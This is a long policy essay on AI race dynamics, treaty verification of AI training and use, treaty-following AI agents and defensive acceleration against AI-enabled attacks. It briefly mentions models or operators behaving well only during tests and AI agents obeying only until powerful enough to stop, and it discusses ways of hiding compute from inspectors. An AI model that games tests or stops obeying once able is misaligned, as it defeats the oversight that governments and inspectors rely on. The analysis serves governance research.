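In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence because its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage. They accept this premise but argue that it makes racing extremely dangerous, because if superintelligence could defeat China, China has good reason to stop the American project by force.

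Better secrecy would not necessarily help. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China may keep pace and deny the United States a decisive lead. If they can't, China may conclude that only an attack would stop the United States. The project would also be hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. China might hold off attacking if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and an American victory far from certain.

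Katzke and Futerman add that the winner might lose control of its AI, or that the few people in charge of it might end American democracy. If AI always obeyed, the danger of losing control would disappear. The danger to democracy would remain, and so would the danger of war, because China would have just as much to fear from an obedient American system.

However, the assumption makes restraint harder to achieve. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if the other raced. Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *p* should hold back too if

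10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

or whenever *p* is above about 11%. Verification could be very unreliable and still be good enough.

Racing alone is worth only 2 here because Katzke and Futerman expect it to end badly. If AI is sure to obey, a government may value racing alone more highly. At a value of 9, it needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival is holding back before it will hold back too. Above 10, it would rather race even if it is certain that its rival is holding back, so the treaty has to make cheating unrewarding as well as visible. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Without the fear of losing control, that conclusion depends heavily on how much governments fear war.

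### How much risk of war is too much?

Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a government, losing is worth −10 and a negotiated tie is worth 1. The leader wins with probability 0.6, so racing is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

This is better than the tie. But if racing also raises the chance of war by *q*, and a war reduces the payoff by 100, then racing is worth only 2 − 100*q*, and the tie is better once *q* exceeds 1%.

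The follower wins with probability 0.4, so racing is worth −2 to it even without a war. It would therefore prefer a tie, so the leader is the government that needs persuading. The follower will still race if the leader does, because certain defeat is worth −10.

All of these numbers are invented, and changing them can make a large difference.

| Change to the example | Value of racing, ignoring war | Tie is better once *q* exceeds |
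|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1% |
| Leader wins with probability 0.9 | 8 | 7% |
| War costs 20 | 2 | 5% |
| Winning is worth 3 and losing −3 | 0.6 | Tie is always better |
| 30% of victories lead to dictatorship at home, worth −10 | −1.6 | Tie is always better |
| 20% chance that the rival cheats on the tie and wins | 2 | 3.2% |

Advocates of racing tend to be confident that the leader will win, while people who expect successful espionage are not. If Fearon is right, winning and losing would probably matter less than either side thinks. The risk of dictatorship should worry most citizens, but a president who expects to become the dictator may count it as a benefit. How much harm a war would do depends on whether it stops at damaged data centres or becomes nuclear.

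*q* is the hardest value to estimate. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. If one in three is right for such a crisis, an AI race with only a 3% chance of causing one would bring *q* to 1%. Kennedy was guessing, and governments may be more careful now. Mueller and three colleagues argued in a 2025 article that AI probably won't cause the next big war. But that is compatible with a 5% chance, which would be enough to make the tie better in the original example.

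This comparison is still too generous to a treaty, because hotlines and better-protected nuclear forces would lower *q* even if the race continued.

### What a treaty against war would contain

The least burdensome measure is an agreement to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands. It would apply to how armed forces use AI and leave companies free to develop it. Trump and Xi's agreement on military strikes partly does this, though working out how to check compliance is a separate problem. Any nuclear state could launch by mistake, so the agreement should include all of them, especially those whose forces are most vulnerable.

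The leading countries could also tell each other in advance about major training runs and new systems. Brundage suggests this, along with visits to research facilities and an accounting system that shows how most of a country's computing power is used. The aim would be to reduce "dark compute", the part that nobody can account for, to an acceptable level.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps makes a case for transparency that also counts against a long halt. She thinks uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than AI itself, and that faster, more open development could be safer than years of secrecy. She compares the present to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other. She also hopes advanced AI will help leaders foresee how rivals would react to their decisions.

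Her argument supports openness better than it supports fast development, which leaves a government less time to check what it has learned and decide what to do. Openness can also alarm a government instead of reassuring it. If inspectors report that a rival is three months from a decisive advantage, they may provoke the attack that the treaty was meant to prevent. Openness therefore works best alongside a rule that stops either side from getting so far ahead so quickly.

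Such a rule could limit the size of each step. For example, each country might have to give six months' notice before starting a training run more than three times as large as any previously declared run. Both could continue to advance, but the one behind would have time to catch up or object. The treaty would also need to cover sudden gains from AI that does AI research, since these might not require a larger training run.

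These limits are meant to give each side enough warning of a breakout, meaning an attempt to abandon the agreement and quickly build a decisive system. A breakout must take longer than the other side needs to notice and respond. A government that trusts it will have this warning does not have to attack because of a rumour. It could use the time to negotiate, restart its own programme or prepare its defences.

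Suppose, as an invented example, that a decisive system requires 10^28 FLOP and the leader can train it on 500,000 H100s. At half their peak speed, training would take about 230 days. That gives the follower enough warning if it needs 30 days to notice and 60 to respond. But if better algorithms reduce the required computation threefold in a year, training would take only 77 days, less than the 90 the follower needs. Limiting each project to 100,000 chips would lengthen training to about 385 days, provided that a government could not secretly combine several projects.

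This limit erodes as a compute cap does, so the parties would have to keep revising it, but they would not have to stop all progress. If both countries get better algorithms at the same time, neither gains on the other, and they can restore the warning time by changing how many chips a project may use or by inspecting more often. A breakthrough that only one country knows about is more dangerous because it both changes the balance between them and shortens the warning time.

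For someone worried only about war, the absolute level of AI therefore matters less than the gap between rivals and how fast that gap could grow. Two countries with equally powerful systems may be safer than two with weaker systems if one is about to pull far ahead. A low cap like MIRI's keeps permitted systems further from decisive ones, which could increase the warning time. But if the chips remain usable, it also increases the advantage a cheat could gain over everyone who obeys. Hendrycks and colleagues regard mutual disarmament in AI as unstable, as it would be with nuclear weapons. A low cap would be stable only if inspectors controlled the unused chips as well as the training runs.

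A treaty of this kind would need to limit development only in the United States and China at present, and in any other country or alliance that became able to compete with them. If a country such as Belgium trained a model larger than the treaty's limit, other countries would not be frightened enough to start a nuclear war. The limits would also have to cover data centres that the bound countries control abroad, since an American or Chinese project in the Gulf could upset the balance as easily as one at home.

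Russia is a harder case. Katzke and Futerman name it alongside China as a country that might see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. Russia could attack the country leading the race even if it could not win the race itself. It would therefore make sense to give Russia the same notice and some of the same access to inspections, even if it had no AI project large enough to limit.

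## Whether rules on use can be verified without rules on development

Russian inspectors who visited an American data centre could become fairly confident that nobody there was training a giant model, but they would learn almost nothing about whether American officers let software decide when to launch missiles. This difference is the best argument that supporters of a strict treaty have against people who only want rules on use.

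Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and usually months of work, while using one can take few chips and little time. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need 2 × 10^17 operations (FLOP) to process a million tokens, or about ten novels. One H100 chip running at half speed can do this in just over three minutes. A training run at the MIRI cap takes five million times as many operations.

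A government that worries only about how its rivals use AI might therefore agree to limit what everyone builds, because it could at least tell whether the others were complying. It would then support the same treaty as people who fear losing control of AI, but for a different reason.

The MIRI team expects controls on running models to be more invasive than controls on training. It says in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments need both once somebody has trained a dangerous model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists computing power among the most promising things to verify.

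### Checking what people build

Inspectors would start with the chip registers and site visits that the MIRI agreement relies on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible today, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a cheaper check, in which the authorities ask a buyer at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to comply.

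Finding undeclared chips is harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how well outsiders could spot data centres of different sizes, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table adds how long each data centre would take to complete a training run at half speed.

| Hidden H100s | What a satellite would see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
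| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of building | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 116 days | 32 years |

Finishing a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a few months requires a site that satellites can probably find, but a run at the MIRI cap fits in a building that looks like a hotel. A government that wants a cap mainly because caps are easy to check should ask for a much higher one than MIRI's.

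Even a high cap could be evaded. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million of the world's 20 million leading AI chips may be hard to trace to an owner, and they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A state might also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and think a determined government could tolerate the loss of efficiency.

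At a declared site, inspectors need to tell training from running a model. Chips draw power in different patterns for the two tasks. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia chip and distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A meter for a whole data centre gets a less clear signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) still detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, but in simulated data. Nobody has yet shown that either method works in a real data centre.

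Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between chips. During training, chips exchange huge numbers of adjustments to the model, whereas a model that answers questions only has to send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a slow connection out of each group. The chips could still run a chatbot but would be far too slow at training a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind without reading any code. The main drawback is that the restriction might also prevent people from generating images and video.

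An operator could also account for its chips' time. At half speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^27 operations a year. To show that it did not secretly do a run of 10^25 FLOP, the operator has to account for all but 0.3% of those operations. It could keep a log and let inspectors rerun a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another way to show that a cluster ran no undeclared work, but does not address whether the declared work was allowed.

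### Checking what people do

The same accounting would not detect a small use. The ten novels' worth of text would take less than a ten-billionth of that data centre's annual computing capacity, so no auditor would notice if it were missing from the log.

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors who want to verify how people use a model have to know about every running copy and ensure that each is properly overseen. Publishing the weights makes it practically impossible to know about every copy. Overseeing each copy is also difficult, because meters and cameras do not reveal what a model is working on. A model answering questions about sport looks almost the same from outside as one answering questions about hacking, so somebody has to read the conversations or everyone has to trust a program that does.

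AI companies already run monitoring programs to catch prohibited requests. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks they could easily add another forbidden topic but would find it very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covered everything.

Whistleblowers can reveal secret uses as well as secret training runs. Scher points to the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body might also offer asylum to informants and their families. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cautions that whistleblowing works less well for small operations, because fewer people know about them.

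However, training is not always easier to check than use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on training or running models inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain limited even then.

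Verification therefore depends mostly on the size and location of the activity. Inspectors may eventually be able to check both training and use in large data centres, but they will have trouble checking either on a few chips in a basement. If Harack and colleagues are right, the argument for limiting development as a substitute for limiting use is strongest over the next few years and could weaken after that.

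Some development limits are also hard to check. A cap becomes less effective over time unless governments also restrict research, and some research needs very few chips. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If AI systems take over the research, inspectors will have to read what those systems are working on, an intrusion that limits on development were supposed to avoid.

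### What the weapons conventions suggest

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can ban a purpose that inspectors cannot see. A company may make phosgene for plastics but not for artillery shells. Chlorine, which disinfects drinking water, is not on the convention's lists of monitored chemicals, but using it as a weapon is still a violation.

Inspectors monitor the materials instead. The strictest rules cover substances such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The convention sets no limit on phosgene, which industry needs in bulk, but companies that make more than a certain amount have to report it and may receive inspectors, who can examine records and, as Scher notes, interview staff. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which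 has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

An AI treaty of this kind would forbid certain uses and require states to declare their large data centres and training runs. It would need a cap only if large models were more like sarin than phosgene. They seem much more like phosgene, since companies build them to write software and answer questions. Inspectors can see large training runs, which is a good reason to monitor them but does not by itself justify banning them.

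Supporters of the cap can reasonably answer that monitoring without one gives much less warning with AI than with chemicals. A government that diverts phosgene to its army still has to fill shells and store them, which takes time and leaves traces. But it can switch an AI model from peaceful work to hacking by typing a different instruction.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The ban probably still discourages governments from openly making such weapons. But a government that will give up an important advantage only if its rivals do too should not rely on an AI treaty without inspections.

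### Three hard cases

An inspector could watch a nuclear launch exercise and see whether an officer has to turn a key. Interviews might reveal whether officers are free to refuse. The inspector could not tell whether officers approve whatever the computer recommends, or whether engineers will install different software the next day. No nuclear power is likely to let foreigners study the code of its command system, because they might find a way to disable it.

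A cap on training would not help much here, because a simple program that launches missiles when sensors detect explosions and headquarters stops responding would break the rule without any modern AI. The best hope is that most leaders want to keep the decision to launch for themselves. A rule they would mostly follow anyway is useful even with weak verification, especially if exercises and military talks make following it a habit.

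An inspector could ask a company's public model for help making biological weapons and check that it refuses. The company could also show records of the requests it has blocked. But as Baker and colleagues point out, testing public products does not reveal secret uses, and a dishonest operator might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. The inspector would also miss a terrorist with downloaded weights and a military laboratory with its own model. Better evidence might come from outside AI, such as orders for DNA or laboratory equipment.

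A development limit helps more in this case, but only until better algorithms make it possible to build models with the necessary ability without exceeding the cap. Inspectors could also test models before anyone publishes their weights, which does not require seeing how people use the models afterwards.

**Mass surveillance.** Watching a whole population takes enough computing power for inspectors to notice. For example, a model with ten billion parameters that processed 10,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people would need 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or about 2,300 H100s running at half speed. Inspectors could find the chips if the government declared them, and could also see street cameras and software contracts. But to learn whether the chips were being used to read private messages or to help an online shop's customers, inspectors would have to look at the messages too, which would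 further invade the victims' privacy.

A government that watched only a million suspected opponents would need two or three H100s, which inspectors would have little chance of finding. Training the model would not reveal the surveillance either. It takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with ten billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the MIRI cap. The government could also use an existing model.

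Politics makes domestic surveillance even harder to verify. Other countries have an obvious interest in preventing an accidental nuclear launch or an epidemic, but few governments would risk a trade deal to find out how another treats its own citizens. The government under suspicion would also call the surveillance ordinary police work. Where courts, journalists and opposition parties are free to expose it, they are more likely to do so than foreign inspectors.

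### Harmless models blocked, dangerous uses missed

Scher and Thiergart want limits on training, but they call the computing power used in training "a highly imperfect proxy for risk". They focus on it partly because nobody yet knows how to sort future AI projects into dangerous and safe ones.

A cap used in this way can stop a hospital from commissioning a large model to design medicines, even if the developer keeps the weights secure and screens every user. The MIRI agreement would allow exemptions for such work, but officials would then have to judge what each model was for, which the cap was meant to make unnecessary. The cap also does nothing about models already in circulation. In the three hard cases, it would barely affect nuclear launch or mass surveillance and would only delay help with biological weapons.

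A defender might reasonably compare the cap to a speed limit, which also restricts careful drivers and misses some dangerous ones. Police enforce speed limits because they can measure speed but not care, and the limits work because driving fast is more dangerous. Similarly, a cap is a sensible substitute for rules on use only if the use that people fear needs a large model.

That is more plausible for domination and for a war over who will dominate, since overpowering a nuclear state would probably take an enormous amount of computing power. A government with these fears could reasonably accept a limit on the largest projects because it could verify compliance, but it would have much less reason to want a cap as low as MIRI's.

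### AI that refuses to break a treaty

If alignment works, states could build some of the rules into the AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments use AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks on their own) that follow instructions unless an action would violate a particular treaty. For example, an agent that managed a defence ministry's purchases would order fuel and spare parts as usual but refuse to buy equipment for a biological weapon.

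The proposal is meant to reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. A state would not have to show its rivals every order it gave, because its AI agents would refuse the forbidden ones. This could work even for small, private uses that no inspector would see. It also builds on existing practice, since AI companies train models to follow written principles. Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war.

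Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar idea, in which countries agree that their models will not carry out a military first strike. They think developers could probably make current systems follow such rules after a few years of research. For much more advanced systems, they expect the problem to be about as hard as alignment, and they estimate it would take between one and a hundred years to solve.

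Someone who is pessimistic about alignment cannot rely on treaty-following AI agents, because the agents might obey only until they were powerful enough to stop obeying. An optimist expects developers to solve this problem, so can count such agents as another alternative to a cap on development. Anyone who thinks alignment will be easy but still wants to limit development should explain why such agents would not be enough.

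A government able to build an agent that follows treaties might also be able to build one that doesn't, so its rivals would want proof that it was using the one that does. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of the training to confirm that the developer used the agreed rules, then checking that the model in use is the one produced by that training. Testing the model's behaviour would not be enough, because the developer could interfere with the tests. Inspectors would need access to data centres and a register of chips to make it difficult to run other agents in secret, but they would not need a limit on the agents' capabilities.

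A government that depended on a million AI agents would find it hard to secretly replace them all with lawless ones. That offers some protection against surveillance of a whole population, but very little against an automated nuclear launch, which needs only one program.

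## Whether stronger defences would make a treaty unnecessary

A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software does not need to know who is trying to break in or which AI model they are using. Better defences therefore reduce the need to monitor small, private uses of AI, which inspectors find difficult, and they leave companies free to train whatever they like. If most attacks would fail anyway, fear of attacks is a weak reason to limit development.

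### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out the best-known version of this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, rather than slow technology in general. He calls this d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential.

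Much of his list is ordinary. To stop diseases spreading, he suggests air filters, ultraviolet lamps, sewage tests that detect new viruses early, and vaccines that local laboratories can make. Phones and computers could keep each program in its own compartment, so that a hacker who gets into one cannot reach the rest. To counter lies and scams, he favours tools such as Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a social media post when users who normally disagree approve it. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so he wants communities to be able to manage without distant suppliers.

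Buterin insists on decentralisation because he thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Mountains, for example, helped Switzerland keep a system in which cantons hold much of the power and voters decide major questions by referendum. Where attack is easy, someone can offer protection and then stay in power permanently. A defence that relied on one powerful authority would recreate this danger.

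He also thinks the authority may cause the harm or get the facts wrong. In *d/acc* (2025), he complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He had earlier written that he sees "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme and opaque power. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would prefer one body to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years for it. Each poll named a different body, and most respondents chose the wait in all nine. Buterin's followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that some people who distrust central power might accept a halt if it applied to everyone.

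### Buterin's fallback

The objection Buterin found most convincing was that defences might not be ready in time. If superintelligence is only a few years away, nobody will have filtered the air in every school by then. So in 2025 he described the regulation he would support if AI turned out to be both dangerous and close.

He would start with legal liability for people who use AI, companies that offer it and developers who build it. He would also consider holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable. A power company that knew it might have to pay for a disaster caused through its computers would have a strong reason to secure them.

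If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a security chip into industrial AI hardware, which would stop working without weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every device, so the three bodies could not quietly exempt an army. Until a crisis came, the system would inconvenience developers very little.

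Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to do in about five years what needs a supercomputer today. But he continued to favour a treaty. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. In it, he again supported a treaty on the most advanced hardware as probably the least intrusive way to slow risky AI. So the leading advocate of defence does not think it makes a treaty unnecessary, because he thinks defence needs time that a treaty might provide.

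Buterin's concession supports the MIRI agreement less than it might seem to. MIRI wants a low cap now, possibly for decades, whereas Buterin wants a switch to be used only once there are signs that AI close to superintelligence is starting to risk catastrophic damage. Someone who expects AI to obey would not expect to see those signs. They might instead want to use the switch during a wave of AI-assisted attacks, but that would also turn off much of the AI that defenders were using.

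The cut would not do much about domination either. If State A has five times as many chips as State B, it will still have five times as many after both lose 90%. Even a 99% cut would leave 200,000 of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days, so the plan works only if the remaining chips are spread among many owners. Buterin is suspicious of central control, yet his plan would let any one of the three bodies shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, because the hardware needs all three signatures.

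### Resilience and extraordinary measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, make a more political case for defence in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They favour resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, over what they call extraordinary interventions. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to harms that people predict but have not yet seen, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they think it needs.

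A cap on training to prevent misuse has the first two marks, since it restricts every large developer because of what other people might do with a model. Whether it has the third depends on how states adopt it. A treaty that legislatures debate and ratify follows a normal process, but it is harder to say that of a council of two governments that can later rewrite the rules. Some defensive measures also have the second mark. DNA screening burdens suppliers who have never hurt anyone, and Buterin's liability rule could make the victim of a hack pay for the damage.

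Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. A discovery that makes training much cheaper could break it, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences. Resilience relies on several defences, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

Their best example is automated bug-finding. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match unaided. Although criminals could use them too, these programs became a standard defensive tool, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. American encryption policy is a warning about restricting such tools instead. The government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some.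 Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that these changes were painful. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. They also admit that governments have invested far too little in resilience. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they think decades of accumulated procedures and vetoes have left the US government bad at providing these. Restricting a few AI companies is tempting by comparison, because a president can often do it alone.

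This is a serious weakness in their case, because a lighter measure counts against a treaty only if governments will adopt it, and a programme that Congress never funded cannot protect hospitals. However, a treaty like MIRI's also needs competent governments. Officials who cannot organise software updates for hospitals seem unlikely to do a good job of tracking almost every AI chip in the world.

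### Making use of the adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer turns the argument into a question of timing. Let *h* be the time defenders need to harden critical systems and *b* the buffer between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. They may also have *w* months of useful warning before the ability appears, and a rule on publishing models may add a delay of *d*. Defenders are ready in time if

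*h* ≤ *b* + *w* + *d*.

If hardening takes nine months and the buffer is six, defenders will be three months late unless they can lengthen the buffer or work faster. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer through a modest delay before the ability becomes widely available, and through better forecasting, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Governments could also fund faster hardening. A cap on training that postponed the ability would help only if defenders knew what was coming and used the extra time.

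Finishing defences three months late would be bad but not hopeless, at least against hacking. Suppose engineers can secure 100 of 900 water companies a month. If the dangerous ability spreads after six months, 300 companies are still exposed, and the last of them becomes safe three months later. The table shows the total months of exposure across all the companies.

| Extra time for defenders | Companies exposed when the ability spreads | Total months of exposure |
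|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 450 |
| 1 month | 200 | 200 |
| 2 months | 100 | 50 |
| 3 months | 0 | 0 |

The first extra month removes more than half of the exposure, so even a short delay is useful. Engineers can reduce it further by starting with the companies that serve the most people. This estimate is too optimistic if attackers can reach many companies at once, for instance through a shared supplier.

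Forecasts can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A government that had planned its defences around the trend would have had about seven months less warning than it expected, which is longer than the buffer in the example.

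### What defenders did with Mythos

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, tested whether defenders could make use of a head start. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

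Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos itself explains the rise in reported flaws. In May, 21 major organisations reported serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same bugs if anyone had spent that much on them. In curl, a very heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

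Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has been much harder to fix. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to its maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws of every severity, about 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic says it withheld them because publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers, and because many of the reports were still within the customary 90-day disclosure period.

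The later figures are not very reassuring. After five months, Anthropic claimed 421 fixes in its public ledger, a total that the security company VulnCheck could not reconcile with the separate lists of flaws. If that total is right, maintainers fixed about 84 flaws a month. In May, Anthropic estimated that Mythos had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. At 84 a month, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them, but GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with strong hacking skills, was available by September.

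Companies have been far quicker to patch their own code. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker model than Mythos. Funding open-source maintainers would therefore probably do more for defence than further improving bug-finding. Glasswing has expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but it still excludes most of the schools, hospitals and small public agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about.

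### Proving that software is safe

Patching never ends if every new model finds more flaws. Formal verification can avoid this for some programs. An engineer specifies a property the software must have, such as never reading memory it should not touch, and writes a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that the software has it. Writing these proofs by hand is slow and requires expertise.

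According to Bankless, Buterin argued in May 2026 that AI will speed up formal verification and make it one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. Models like Mythos help attackers exploit flaws faster, but they could also help developers find those flaws and prove mathematically that their code is safe before anyone attacks it. He therefore expects cybersecurity to favour defenders eventually, though he concedes that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would do a lot of damage first. The argument is good because even a much better model cannot find a bug that a correct proof has ruled out.

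A proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program never misuses memory would not show that it keeps passwords secret. Buterin himself warned that proofs can miss important assumptions and real-world routes of attack. Some attacks do not need a software flaw. At one Glasswing bank, a criminal who had broken into a customer's email made fake phone calls to try to steal $1.5 million. Mythos helped the bank stop the payment, but verified code would not have prevented anyone from believing the caller.

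### Pathogens

Once a company has written a software patch, it can send it to a billion devices almost for free. An air filter protects one room, and somebody has to buy it, install it and keep replacing it. Vaccines need trials and factories. People also can't be rebuilt with fewer flaws, as software can.

Buterin thinks people could make airborne epidemics very hard to start. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, tests that immediately tell people they are infected could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. If the measures work independently, together they would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so an 18-fold cut would reduce that to one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out.

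The total reduction in transmission depends heavily on how many people the measures reach. If a measure affects only half of transmission and divides that half by *k*, total transmission falls by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/*k*).

| Measure | Reduction if it reaches everyone | Reduction if it reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Immediate testing and isolation | 3-fold | 1.5-fold |
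| Stronger immune defences | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All three | 18-fold | 2.9-fold |

At half coverage, a disease as infectious as measles would still spread quickly, with each case leading to at least four more. A half-finished programme is therefore much less useful against a virus than against hackers, who have to break into the unprotected water companies one by one or find something those companies share.

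Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in software. A hacker can plan and carry out an attack entirely at a computer, but a terrorist who wants to release a virus needs to acquire materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan would put defences at each of these steps, for instance by tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine, though she stresses that she is not a biologist. These measures would also help in a natural epidemic, so governments would benefit from the spending even if no attack ever came.

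Time to build defences may already be short. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had begun for one ability, helping novices make known pathogens, because forecasts had become clear enough. Anyone who relies on defence against this danger should be able to point to filters, stockpiles and vaccines that governments have paid for since then.

### When attackers have the advantage

The MIRI team replies that some technologies will favour attackers, at least for a time, and that some attacks are too cheap to defend against. Hacking plainly favours attackers at the moment. Lee's attacks on Firefox were cheap, while open-source maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found. But the curl result suggests that the attackers' advantage will shrink in well-maintained software, and formal verification could shrink it further. The advantage may last for decades in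 old industrial machines that nobody can update.

The reply is more convincing for pathogens. A virus could spread worldwide before a factory made the first million vaccine doses, and nobody can filter every building within a six-month buffer. Buterin also admits that his biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). He expects defences against these to be easier to imagine and does not think either could kill everyone suddenly, but a government would want more than his intuition before relying on defence alone.

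Even where the MIRI team is right, a cap on training may not be the answer. If attackers have the advantage for two years, defenders need about two more years, which a rule on publishing dangerous models might provide. If the advantage is permanent, a cap alone will not help for long, because better algorithms will make it possible to train dangerous models within the cap. A cap is most useful between these extremes, when defenders need several years and cannot get them by delaying releases.

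### War and domination

Some defences would also make war less likely. A country that can keep its electricity and military communications running through a cyberattack has less reason to panic in a crisis, and its enemy gains less by striking first. Air filters and food stockpiles are safer still, because they don't threaten anybody.

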